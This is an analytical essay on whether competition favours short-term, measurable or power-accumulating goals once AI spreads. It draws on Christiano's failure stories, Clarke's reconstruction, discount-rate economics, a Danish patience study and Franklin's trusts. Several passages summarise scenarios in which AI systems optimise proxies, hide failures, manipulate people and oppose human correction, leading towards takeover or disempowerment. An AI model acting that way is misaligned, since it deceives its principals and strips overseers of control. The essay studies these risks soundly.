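# Time horizons, measurable goals and resource accumulation in arguments from competition

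## The argument that competition favours short-term, measurable goals

Many people who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition to shift control of the future towards actors whose goals pay off soon and are easy to measure, such as this quarter's profit, next month's approval rating or the number of recorded crimes. On this view, actors with slower and vaguer aims, such as helping customers live well or helping a country govern itself wisely, will lose ground to rivals who pursue short-term, measurable goals. This could happen without anyone planning it, because it would follow from ordinary rivalry between firms, parties and states once AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue.

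This prediction mixes together how soon a goal produces results, how easily anyone can check progress towards it, and whether pursuing it leaves a person with more power or less. These properties often go together in practice, which is probably why writers on the subject move from one to another without distinguishing them. But competition need not affect all three in the same way.

### Trial and error

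The best-known version of the argument is in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. He tells two stories of how AI might go wrong without a sudden machine coup. Part I, which is about measurement, starts with a voter named Bob.

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for the action that wins his vote. Trial and error suits this task because each attempt has a clear result. If they instead want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, there is no such result, so they have to understand why their advice is good. Christiano gave other examples of this contrast: reducing reported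 crime versus preventing crime, raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live well, and growing one's wealth on paper versus growing one's effective control over resources.

Machine learning, the method behind current AI systems, widens the gap within each pair because it lets people test enormous numbers of strategies against a score. Tobias Baumann objected in the comments that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and asked why AI would make that worse. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly amounts to trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI in general need not have this bias.

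The story then moves to institutions. People cannot give a machine their real goal, so they give it a measurable proxy. Companies use profit as a proxy for value to customers, police forces use complaints and the public's reported sense of security, and legislators use the appearance of solving problems. At first, people notice when a proxy starts to go wrong, improve it and ban the worst abuses. Then the system grows too complicated for anyone to correct by reasoning, and the corrections are also made by trial and error against some score. Police forces end up hiding their failures and companies manipulating their customers, while their measured results keep improving.

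Christiano mentions competition late and briefly, writing that some states may hit the brakes but will soon fall behind in wealth and military strength. That remark is important to his argument. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises an objection from historical precedent, using a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a practical method for solving linear optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig once used the method to plan his own meals, and the computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The objection is fair where people can go back to common sense without losing ground to a rival, as Dantzig could, but Christiano's cautious states have rivals who would gain on them.

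### "And therefore lose influence"

Christiano left it rather unclear why people could not reverse course once they saw the trouble. Sam Clarke addressed this question in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). In Clarke's reconstruction, measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning is especially good at pursuing them while the alignment problem remains unsolved. People therefore aim AI at proxies in policing, lawmaking and markets, and let it make more and more decisions. By the time the proxies diverge from what people want, humanity can no longer take those decisions back.

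Clarke gave five mechanisms that might make the loss permanent. Four are lobbying by those who profit, honest disagreement about whether things are going badly, the loss of human skills, and opposition from the AI systems themselves. The fifth, "short-term incentives and collective action", concerns competition. Clarke argued that most actors have some short-term objectives, such as profit or re-election. An actor who declines to use AI because they foresee that the proxies will fail will probably fall behind in those objectives "and therefore lose influence", as when competitors take a firm's market or voters choose another candidate. Actors therefore have a reason to use AI even though they might all do better if everyone held back.

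Clarke gives the example of an American police department with a crime-rate target and a tight budget. It uses predictive software because this costs less than staff who could think through questions of bias. A chief who sees the harm still cannot drop the software without risking a rise in reported crime and damage to his own career. Figures from CompStat, the system American departments use to track crime and police activity, can be far from accurate. In one year, by Clarke's account, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are best treated as an illustration.

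Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was not sure that the police software illustrated short-term incentives. Someone who had full power to decide and cared about the long run might also choose the software because of lower crime and lower costs. Clarke conceded the point. If Shah is right, the chief's problem comes from what the figures leave out and what happens to chiefs with bad figures, and may have little to do with his time horizon.

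### A vocabulary

A principal is the person or institution whose goals an employee, a firm or an AI system has the job of serving. A baker who hires a shop manager, for example, is the manager's principal. An obedient AI does what its principal wants. If the baker asks it to order flour for the week, it orders the flour she has in mind and does not buy a worse grade to make the bill look good.

A principal's discount rate is the yearly rate at which she values later results less than present ones. At ten per cent, £110 next year is worth the same to her as £100 today. A patient principal, such as a baker who plants a walnut tree for her grandchildren, has a low rate. Measurability means how easily and reliably someone can check whether a principal is achieving a goal. A baker can read the day's takings off the till roll, but nobody can say with much confidence whether her shop has made the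 street friendlier.

Influence means money, office, force or anything else that its holder can use for many different ends. The baker's savings and her seat on the town council both count. Christiano uses the word just as broadly, and told a commenter that control of the military was a central example. Accumulation is growth in a principal's influence, whether the principal wants it for its own sake or for later use. The baker accumulates when she puts her profit into a second oven, which brings in more profit. Consumption means spending influence on what the principal values in a way that does not return it, such as taking a holiday or giving free bread to the hungry.

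Selection is a process by which some kinds of principal gain a larger share of influence than others. If bakers who reinvest open ten shops each, while bakers who give their bread away keep one, the reinvestors will own most of the town's bakeries, even though no baker has changed her goals.

Strategy-stealing means copying a rival's way of gaining influence while keeping one's own goals for how to use it. If a chain bakery starts opening at six, the independent baker across the road can do the same and still leave her money to the hospital. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examined the idea that people could always do this against AI systems with goals of their own. On this assumption, for any strategy an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. If that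 is true, and people do copy, competition doesn't favour some final goals over others. Anyone who argues that competition favours short-term or measurable goals therefore has to explain what stops people with other goals from copying their rivals.

### Three claims in one word

The inference Clarke marks with "therefore" combines claims about time horizons, measurement and power, and evidence for any one of them does little to support the others.

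On this argument, competition takes influence away from people who care about distant results. But the short-term objectives in Clarke's account are profit and re-election, which patient people also want because money and office now are useful for almost anything later. The actors who lose out are those who decline to use AI, and they may be patient, squeamish or badly advised.

The claim about measurement is that people whose goals are easy to count get more out of AI than people whose goals are hard to count. It does not assume that anyone is impatient. Christiano linked measurable goals to short-term ones when he opened by saying that trial and error works for goals "easily measured over short time periods", but he did not treat them as the same thing. Later in Part I, he described the system as a whole pursuing some easily measured objective "potentially over longer timescales", and in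 the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* he counted a firm's wish to survive over the long term as an easily measured goal.

The argument also claims that whoever meets a short-term objective gains influence by doing so. This is true of profit and re-election, because money and office are forms of influence, but it is false of many other goals. Someone who wants to win a hot-dog-eating contest this afternoon has a short-term, measurable goal, but winning won't make him more powerful. *What failure looks like* also treats the tendency to gather power separately, in Part II, which concerns AI systems, companies and officials that try to expand their own influence and so tend to end up with more of it. Part I's list of pairs puts effective control over resources on the hard-to-measure side, opposite wealth on paper, so a firm could meet its financial targets every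 year and still lose power.

Clarke's historical cases give further reason to separate the claims. Farming communities displaced hunter-gatherers because they grew more numerous and stronger in war, even though farming arguably left people less healthy. This is a case of accumulation, and it doesn't require farmers to have been less patient than foragers. In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to sell, since the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. The British used the land to bring in settlers and, over decades, to dominate an economy built on agriculture. Clarke treats this as a case of short-term incentives, which fits the sellers, but the buyers gained their advantage by acquiring an asset whose benefits came slowly.

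Other writers have tied short-term and measurable goals together more closely than Christiano did. The blogger Zvi, commenting on Christiano's essay, wrote that civilisation had little ability left to get anything that "can't be measured in a short term feedback loop", so a goal has to be both short-term and measurable to survive. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that replace workers with AI. A hiring freeze shows up in this quarter's figures, but nobody can trace the lack of experienced maintainers five years later to any one decision. Because the harm in this example is both delayed and untraceable, the example cannot show which of the two features misleads the manager.

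The merger is explicit in an economic model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is driving down the cost of doing anything measurable while the cost of checking the work stays high, and that competition pushes firms to deploy AI whose output nobody has verified. They write the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is the price of an expert's time, t is the time until the true outcome reveals itself, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler error reveals itself in milliseconds and a venture investment in years. If the truth takes ten times as long to arrive, checking costs ten times as much. For reasoning inside an AI that no human can inspect, Catalini and colleagues let t go to infinity. Lateness and obscurity thus become a single number. That is reasonable for a firm deciding how far to trust an agent's work,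 since it bears the risk of error in the meantime. It is less helpful for working out who wins a competition. A ten-year bond takes ten years to pay in full, and its owner knows to the penny what she is due; there is no obvious reason why she should lose ground to someone who trades daily.

Even the term "short-term" is ambiguous. In the discussion of Christiano's strategy-stealing essay, a commenter called riceissa listed six senses in which a preference could be short or long, including how far into the future it extends and how much reflection it is based on. Christiano replied that by "short" he meant only two of these.

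### If the machines obey

Christiano offered his two stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He still has a similar worry. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years and complained that training rewards AI for high scores and does not teach it to help people. Patel (2026), introducing an interview with him the same month in *Paul Christiano*, described the aim of alignment as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it".

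If intent alignment were solved, a policing system whose principal asked for a safer city would try to make the city safer, and would hide nothing. If the department still focused on reducing reported crime, it would be because the chief, or the people who decide on the chief's job, had asked for that. Misaligned machines could no longer explain the drift towards measurable goals. Clarke's claim that machine learning is especially good at pursuing such goals would no longer support the argument either, because Clarke made it conditional on alignment remaining unsolved. Any remaining drift would have to come from what principals want, or from what competition does to principals who want different things. Clarke suspected that some would remain, and said in a footnote that the same outcome might follow even with intent alignment solved, but left that possibility for another time. Kulveit, Douglas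 and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their hold on the economy and the state without any deliberate grab for power by AI.

If every side has obedient AI, competition could select against long horizons, goals that are hard to check, or goals whose pursuit uses up influence. The remedy depends on which of these it is. Longer terms of office and patient investors would help if the problem were impatience, and better ways of checking progress would help if it were measurement. Neither would do much for a baker who gives her bread away. She may be patient and know exactly how many loaves she has handed out, but her goal still uses up resources that could have gained her influence.

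## How the three properties come apart

The baker who gives her bread away illustrates only one combination of the three properties. If each property can take two values, there are eight combinations, and each describes a believable person or institution.

| Time horizon | Measuring the goal | Effect on influence | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Easy | Accumulates | An endowment whose trustees want it to be the world's largest in a hundred years |
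| Patient | Easy | Consumes | A trust that pays to keep a harbour light burning every night for ever |
| Patient | Hard | Accumulates | A church that wants sincere belief to spread over many generations |
| Patient | Hard | Consumes | Trustees who support a small language community indefinitely |
| Impatient | Easy | Accumulates | A manager who wants to run the biggest firm in the industry this year |
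| Impatient | Easy | Consumes | A mayor who wants the largest firework display on record this New Year's Eve |
| Impatient | Hard | Accumulates | An adviser who wants the prime minister's real trust before the summer |
| Impatient | Hard | Consumes | A host who spends a fortune on making his friends happy this weekend |

The endowment and the harbour trust plan equally far ahead, and both can easily check their progress, the endowment from its accounts and the harbour trust by looking out of the window. Success brings the endowment more money, whereas the harbour trust has to pay for electricity. The language trustees are as patient as the harbour trust and spend as steadily, but their progress is harder to measure. They can count speakers, but not learn from the count whether children joke and quarrel in the language or only recite it at school. The manager wants to be big, much like the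 endowment, and the main difference is that the manager wants to get there by December.

Some of these examples need defending. The manager might achieve his goal by borrowing heavily to buy his rivals, and the firm might collapse the year after. He would still have gained influence for as long as it lasted, which is enough for the label to apply. The adviser's goal counts as accumulation because a prime minister's trust is useful for almost anything. The goal is hard to measure because prime ministers are also friendly to people they don't trust.

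History gives some support to the example of a church that plans far ahead and gathers resources for a goal it can't easily measure. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, the economist Robin Hanson describes religious and ideological preaching as a fairly clear case of groups making sacrifices now for gains much later. They teach the young, preach to possible converts and try to keep existing members from leaving. New members bring money and votes, and some become preachers themselves. A church can count attendance but can't easily tell how many attendees believe. Hanson presents such groups as an exception, so this combination may be rare.

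The table shows that no property guarantees or rules out another. It doesn't show how common each combination is, and real principals don't fit neatly into its rows, because patience comes in degrees and most people have several goals at once. For example, a baker may run her shop to get rich and her Sunday stall to feed the hungry.

### Why the properties often travel together

Short-term results are easier to measure partly because there are more of them. A baker who changes her window display every Monday gets 52 results a year. If she trains an apprentice for ten years, she gets one result in a decade, and by then the price of flour and the neighborhood have changed too, so she can't be sure what her training achieved.

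Even specialists in measurement find long tasks hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR mostly pays human experts to do each task, records how long they take, and then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had only estimated the human completion times for most of its longer tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier estimates had typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing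 tasks. Much of the difficulty is cost, and a richer laboratory could buy more timings. The link between length and poor measurement is still real, because how measurable something is depends partly on the cost of measuring it.

Progress toward a distant goal can be easy to measure when something observable now tracks it. An endowment's trustees can judge from each year's accounts whether the fund is on course to be large next century, because its future size grows out of its present size. Where no such figure exists, a good judge's estimate can sometimes be used instead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed training AI on immediate rewards alone, while including in each reward an overseer's estimate of how much the step would help later. Some short-term goals, meanwhile, are hard to measure. A host who wants his friends to enjoy a weekend can't learn much from their telling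 him on Sunday evening that they had a lovely time, because they would say so even if they hadn't.

Patience and accumulation go together for a different reason. Someone who wants a thing in fifty years has time for investments to pay off. He also can't foresee exactly what he will need, so he has reason to hold money or office, which he can use in many ways. Christiano stressed this flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Wanting power also gives people a reason to look ahead. In a comment on Clarke's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argued that anyone who seeks economic, political or military gain can expect large returns from long-term planning.

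But some distant goals require spending now. If the language trustees invest their whole budget for sixty years, they will end up rich, but there may be nobody left to teach the children. Their time horizon is as long as the endowment's, and it is the reason they spend every year. Someone can also accumulate resources without a long time horizon. The manager can enjoy running a large firm today without thinking about what he might do with it later.

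The distinction between consumption and impatience is easy to lose. Under the heading "Other preferences", Christiano suggested treating people who spend resources on things other than long-run influence roughly as people who care less about the long term. That fits the host but not the language trustees. Lukas Finnveden sorted Christiano's list of difficulties into groups in a comment. He put the advantages of easily checked goals in one group, and people's wish to stay alive, to keep in touch with the world and to satisfy their other preferences in another. This separated measurement from consumption but left consumption and impatience together.

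Pursuing a measurable goal often increases influence, because people find it useful to count influence. A buyer and a seller have to agree on how much money changed hands, and candidates have to agree on who won the most votes. Someone who sets out to make money therefore gets both a clear score and more power. But many things that can be counted, such as the mayor's fireworks, confer no lasting power, and some kinds of power, such as the adviser's, are never counted.

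These tendencies don't add up to the bundle that the argument from competition needs. If near goals are usually measurable, and measurable goals usually add to influence, one might expect near goals to add to influence as well. Yet patience gives people a reason to accumulate, which pulls the other way. A little arithmetic shows how far the tendencies can coexist. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two things go together. Write a for the correlation between nearness and measurability, and b for the correlation between measurability and accumulation. The correlation between nearness and accumulation can then be no lower than

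a × b − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

If a and b are both 0.8, this comes to 0.28, so short-term goals would have to correlate positively with accumulation and patient goals negatively. For patience to correlate positively with accumulation, at least one of the other two correlations has to be below about 0.71. A writer who relies on all three tendencies at full strength is therefore assuming correlations that can't all hold at once. Nobody seems to have measured these correlations across real principals.

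### What "short-term" can mean

"Short-term" can describe the outcomes a principal ultimately cares about, the length of a task, or the time until someone evaluates it. A woman who plants an oak wood for her great-grandchildren cares about a result a century away, but the planting takes her a weekend, and a forester can count the surviving saplings after one summer. A mason who spends ten years on a cathedral may care only about this week's wages. A discount rate describes what these people care about, not how long their work takes or when someone inspects it.

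In AI research, "time horizon" usually refers to the difficulty of tasks. METR measures this by how long a human expert would need, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complicated program can be a long task, because each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Task length is separate from how far ahead an AI or its principal cares, since an obedient AI capable of a month's work could put all of it into planning its principal's weekend.

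How often people evaluate their investments can differ from how far ahead they plan. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, describe a young investor with a planning horizon of thirty years, until retirement, but an evaluation period of three months, because she feels the gain or loss each time her mutual fund sends a quarterly letter. They also compare Mr X, who invests a bonus every January to pay for a holiday the following Christmas, with Ms Y, who invests hers for a retirement thirty years away but checks it annually. In their model, where people judge investments by gains and losses and feel losses more keenly, the two choose roughly the same mix of shares and bonds, so an observer couldn't tell from the portfolios alone which of them was saving for retirement. Apparently short-sighted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a high discount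 rate unless one also knows how often the person checks the results.

Wei Dai, who writes often about AI safety, repeatedly asked in the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing essay what Christiano meant by "short-term preferences". Christiano hoped to build AI that would serve such preferences, partly because people generally want to be able to correct their AI. Wei Dai doubted that such an AI could keep up with rivals that planned far ahead. Christiano replied that he meant something closer to making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits, or even "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He was not thinking of an order to start a car company because someone had heard that car companies were profitable.

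This surprised Wei Dai, because Christiano's earlier writings described much smaller wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was, probably unintentionally, using a narrow meaning when he argued that the AI would be safe and a broad one when he argued that it could compete.

Issa Rice, who commented as riceissa, then drew up the list of six senses. It included distance in time, depth of reflection, whether an AI judges one action at a time or works towards an open-ended goal, how far its search for a plan extends, and whether a person could understand the reasons for a plan or only check them with help. Christiano kept distance in time and judging one action at a time. Another commenter, Abram Demski, didn't see why distance in time belonged there. He pointed out that people like the taste of sweets and junk food but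 hold back because of the later effects. An AI that ignored those effects would conclude that people wanted sweets.

Christiano answered that he did not often consider the idea of "terminal preferences over the near future", meaning things that people want soon and for their own sake. He had been thinking of wishes about the near future that people rank by their later consequences. His examples were control, knowledge and acquiring resources.

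A user with "short-term preferences" in this sense can be as patient as the endowment. She asks for something near, such as money or control, because it will be useful to her later, so her request for flexible influence isn't evidence that she is impatient. Wei Dai's complaint about the wording was fair, since Christiano admitted that in an earlier post he had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term". Wei Dai later listed the difference between the two as settled in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification, a method Christiano proposed for training AI).

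Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano distinguished more carefully between time and measurement. He worried that society might end up pursuing "generalizations of short-term metrics" if large organisations work better when they pursue them. He chose this phrase because he thought an exclusive focus on short-term metrics could correct itself over the very long run. His remaining worry was about metrics, which could guide a society for centuries.

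### The police software again

Shah doubted that Clarke's police example shows short-term incentives, and his doubt looks stronger once these meanings are separated. Clarke saw the predictive software as flawed because it was biased against people of colour, and departments couldn't remove the bias because nobody knew how to design software that pursued fairness. Shah pointed out that the alternative to the software might bring more crime and higher costs, and would still leave the bias of human officers. He called the point something of a nitpick and said he knew very little about how large the bias was.

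The difference between a short time horizon and a measurable goal matters for a theory of competition. Clarke doesn't say how far ahead the police chief cares, and the harm isn't especially delayed. When officers stop a man because of a biased prediction, he suffers that same day. The department can overlook him because its crime figures don't measure unfairness, and a chief with a job for life might overlook him too if he had the same figures.

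Clarke conceded the point but raised a possible harm that Shah's comparison had left out. Using the software now could entrench it, or set a precedent for using similar software later, when more capable systems could do greater harm. A patient chief would give this more weight than an impatient one, so it could make the case a real example of short-term incentives. But Clarke said it was hard to quantify, which means even a patient chief might misjudge it. A fairer test would compare a chief who had a job for life with one who had an accurate count of wrongful stops, and see which of them gave up the software.

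## What competition does to impatient principals

If we consider only discount rates, and not how easily a goal can be checked, competition seems to push in the opposite direction from the one Clarke described. People who care more about distant results save more, so they end up owning a larger share of resources. On this argument, impatient people lose influence because they spend more of what they have.

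Christiano made this case in 2013, six years before he wrote about Bob and Alice. He disagreed with a claim he often heard, that evolution would eventually eliminate kindness and leave only ruthless self-interest. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive and gather resources first. The altruist won't stand aside while the egoist expands, so both have the same reasons to save, invest and defend themselves, and neither final goal has a built-in advantage. Caring about the distant future does give people an advantage, because those who don't care about it have no reason to acquire influence over it.

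Christiano gave examples from finance, population and politics. Patient investors eventually hold much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children as a way of shaping it. Citizens who care what their government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs on this year's disputes. He concluded that the people with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who had cared about that distant time from the start. He thought this was one of the more solid predictions about an uncertain future.

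Hanson (2018) reached a similar conclusion from history in *Long Views Are Coming*. He wrote that genes, organisms and cultures have always competed over the distant future, yet nearly all their behaviour deals with the short term. Foragers planned little further than the hunt. Farmers learned to plan for a year, storing grain for winter and seed for spring, and modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson expected competition to keep rewarding longer plans until the dominant groups both cared about the distant future and knew how to plan for it. He looked forward to this and proposed calling its start "Long View Day". He also thought nobody needed to wait for anyone else, since any nation, city, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead than its rivals.

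In *Long Views Are Competitive* Hanson added that a longer horizon leaves a person less free. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours has to avoid falling off a cliff, but she needn't work or eat, and she can betray her friends if it gets her what she wants today. If she cares about the next decade, she needs a job and the goodwill of other people, and she has to compete for both. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but not the next few decades. Hanson complained that people who claim to take a long view mostly discuss which future they would like, and pay little attention to the rivals who will limit their choice. (Those rivals can also push a patient principal into short-sighted conduct, if she might go under before her patience pays.)

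### How fast the patient pull ahead

The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Suppose a principal earns a yearly return r on her wealth and spends a fraction c of it each year. Her wealth then grows at r − c, so after t years it is

W(t) = W(0) × e^((r − c) × t)

where W(0) is what she started with and e is about 2.718. If she earns 5 per cent and spends 2 per cent, her wealth grows at 3 per cent.

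How much she chooses to spend depends on her discount rate, written ρ, and on how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from £10,000 a year to £20,000 is then worth as much as going from £20,000 to £40,000. If she spends the same fraction c of her wealth for ever, her total satisfaction, discounted back to today, comes to

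ln(c × W(0)) ÷ ρ + (r − c) ÷ ρ²

The first part is what she gains from taking a bigger slice of her wealth, and the second is what she gains from having more wealth to slice. If she raises c slightly, the first part goes up at the rate 1 ÷ (c × ρ) and the second goes down at the rate 1 ÷ ρ². She does best when the two are equal, which gives

c = ρ

So each year she spends a fraction of her wealth equal to her discount rate, whatever return she earns. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes her richer and more willing to spend, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

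If a patient principal has a discount rate of 1 per cent, an impatient one has a rate of 5 per cent, and both earn the same return, the patient principal's wealth grows four percentage points a year faster, whatever that return is. The table shows the effect when they start equally rich and when the patient principal starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth.

| Years | Her wealth as a multiple of his, from equal starts | Her share, if she starts with 1% |
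|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 55 | 35.5% |
| 150 | 403 | 80.3% |
| 200 | 2,981 | 96.8% |

She passes the halfway mark after about 115 years.

The impatient principal isn't making a mistake. If he and a patient principal start with equal wealth, he spends five times as much as she does in the first year, and her annual spending takes 40 years to catch up with his. He may not feel poorer, because if both earn 7 per cent a year, his wealth still grows at 2 per cent and is more than seven times larger after a century. If both earn 3 per cent, his wealth shrinks at 2 per cent a year and about a seventh of it is left after a century. Selection concerns shares of total wealth, and his share falls equally fast in both cases.

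The assumption of logarithmic utility affects the speed of this result more than its direction. If people care more about keeping their spending steady over time, impatience does less to raise their spending today. Under another common assumption about preferences, the gap in growth rates falls from four points to two, and the patient principal takes 100 years to gain the advantage that the table shows after 50. The other assumptions matter more. An impatient principal who earned four points more than his rival would keep his share forever. The model also assumes that both principals live forever, never change their minds and never lose wealth to taxes, theft or legal disputes. Patience helps only by lowering c, so a principal who spent equally little without caring about the future would do just as well.

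As patient people accumulate machines and buildings, each new one contributes less, so the return on wealth falls until it matches the lowest discount rate in the population. At that return, everyone else wants to spend more than their wealth brings in, so they run it down and eventually live on their wages. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would end up divided between patient households who owned all the capital and impatient ones who owned none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, derived this outcome for the long-run steady state of a simple economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that if households cannot borrow, the most patient one owns all the capital after some finite time.

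In these models, even fairly patient people lose their capital if others are more patient. A household with a discount rate of 1.1 per cent ends up with none if another has a rate of 1 per cent. With a gap that small, though, the growth equation implies that the ratio of their wealth takes a thousand years to change by a factor of 2.7, and few social arrangements last that long.

The result also depends on who joins the economy. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new people keep arriving with no wealth, and the existing owners don't care about the newcomers' welfare. Ramsey's division still appears in some cases, but in others less patient people keep some capital permanently. This is presumably because the newcomers keep capital per person low, which holds the return above the lowest discount rate and gives somewhat less patient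 people a reason to save.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

In theory, then, patient people should be richer. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues tested this by combining an experiment with Danish tax records. They wrote to 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven. About 13 per cent of them, 3,620 people, completed the online experiment in February 2015.

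Each participant began with ten blocks of points, each worth 25 kroner (a little under $4), to be paid in eight weeks. She could delay any number of blocks by another eight weeks, and each delayed block would grow by between 5 and 25 per cent, depending on the round. At the end she spun a wheel that picked one of her decisions, and the researchers paid her for that one. They measured her patience by the average share of blocks she delayed over five rounds. About a fifth of the participants delayed every block in every round.

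Epper and colleagues then split the participants into three equal groups by patience and looked up their wealth for each year from 2001 to 2015. In every year, the most patient third averaged six or seven percentiles higher in the wealth ranking for their age than the least patient third. This gap is about as large as the gap between the most and least educated thirds, and about half the gap between people with the richest and the poorest parents.

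The most patient people in the sample ranked 11.4 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient, a difference of 215,000 kroner, or about half the median person's wealth. Part of this difference arises because patient people stay in education longer. They earned less than the others at 18 but had overtaken them by 40. When the researchers allowed for education, income, school grades, parents' wealth, attitude to risk and many other factors, 8.5 of the 11.4 percentiles remained. They took this as a sign that patient people also save more of what they earn.

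The association almost vanished among the poorest tenth, and among people with less than a month's income in cash or other assets they could easily sell. Someone who can't borrow can't run her wealth down much further, however impatient she is. The association was much stronger among the rich. At the 95th percentile, the difference between the most and the least patient was 615,000 kroner.

Researchers cannot assign patience at random, and Epper and colleagues wrote that their evidence about saving "can only be suggestive". Wealth might make people patient, since people with savings can easily wait eight weeks for a small sum. To test this, they used a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 people aged 18 to 21 whether they would prefer a job with an average salary from the start or one that paid badly for some years and very well afterwards. About three decades later, those who chose the longest wait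 ranked nearly eight percentiles higher in wealth than those who wanted the average salary at once. This makes it less likely that wealth explains the patience, though the gap fell to about three percentiles once the researchers allowed for education, income and earlier wealth.

The study supports the first step of the argument about selection but provides little evidence for or against the rest. Patience alone accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's wealth rank, and most of the other influences had nothing to do with discount rates. The participants were in their thirties and early forties, which leaves little time for compounding. Their choices concerned only the next sixteen weeks, so the experiment can't show whether the people who waited for their kroner also care about the next century. The participants' answers implied average discount rates of between 39 and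 51 per cent a year, which are too high to use sensibly in the growth equation, so the experiment is better at ranking people by patience than at measuring how patient they are.

### Franklin's two cities

Interest, inheritance and trusts have existed for much longer than the 115 years that the patient principal needs to go from 1 per cent to half, yet patient dynasties and foundations don't own most of the world. A few people have tried, more or less deliberately, to build fortunes through patience, and what happened to their money gives some idea of why.

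Benjamin Franklin started out as a printer with money borrowed from two friends. In 1789 he added a clause to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship, and to lend it again as they repaid it. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the other £31,000 to grow for another century, to £4,061,000.

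In the growth equation, Franklin chose an r of 5 per cent and a very low c. Paying out £100,000 of £131,000 once in 200 years has the same effect on the final sum as spending about 0.7 per cent of the fund every year, so he was a little more patient than the 1 per cent principal. The payout was still expensive, because £1,000 left alone at 5 per cent for 200 years would have grown to £17.3 million.

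*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) puts the Boston fund at about $383,000 at the end of its first century, when the sum Franklin projected would have been worth about $638,000. The fund had returned roughly 4.5 per cent a year, half a percentage point less than Franklin expected, which left it two-fifths short of his projection. Philadelphia's fund did far worse, holding $70,800 in 1887, when Boston's held $327,799, according to a Mental Floss history, *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia…*.

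Much of the trouble came from the purpose Franklin had chosen. Factories replaced small workshops, apprenticeships died out, and soon few young men qualified for a loan. In 1884 only three people in Boston had one. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts some of the blame on the managers in both cities, who failed to keep the money lent out. Boston eventually turned to ordinary investments, and by 1922 its fund was invested in the policies of a life insurance company.

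The payout after the first century also led to disputes. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes how Franklin's heirs sued for the Boston money in 1891 and lost. The managers handed $329,300 to the city treasurer in 1894, but a dispute then arose over whether the city's aldermen had the right to act as managers. In 1903 the state's highest court ruled that they did not. The money paid for a technical school, which opened in 1908, seventeen years late.

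The Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* reports that Philadelphia's fund held $172,350 in 1907, when the city gave $133,076 of it to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so had grown to about $2 million by 1990. That is close to 5 per cent a year before inflation, so compounding worked about as well as Franklin had hoped when people left the money alone. *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported that Boston ended up with about $4.5 million. Yenawine compares the combined $6.5 million with the $36 million that Franklin's forecast implied.

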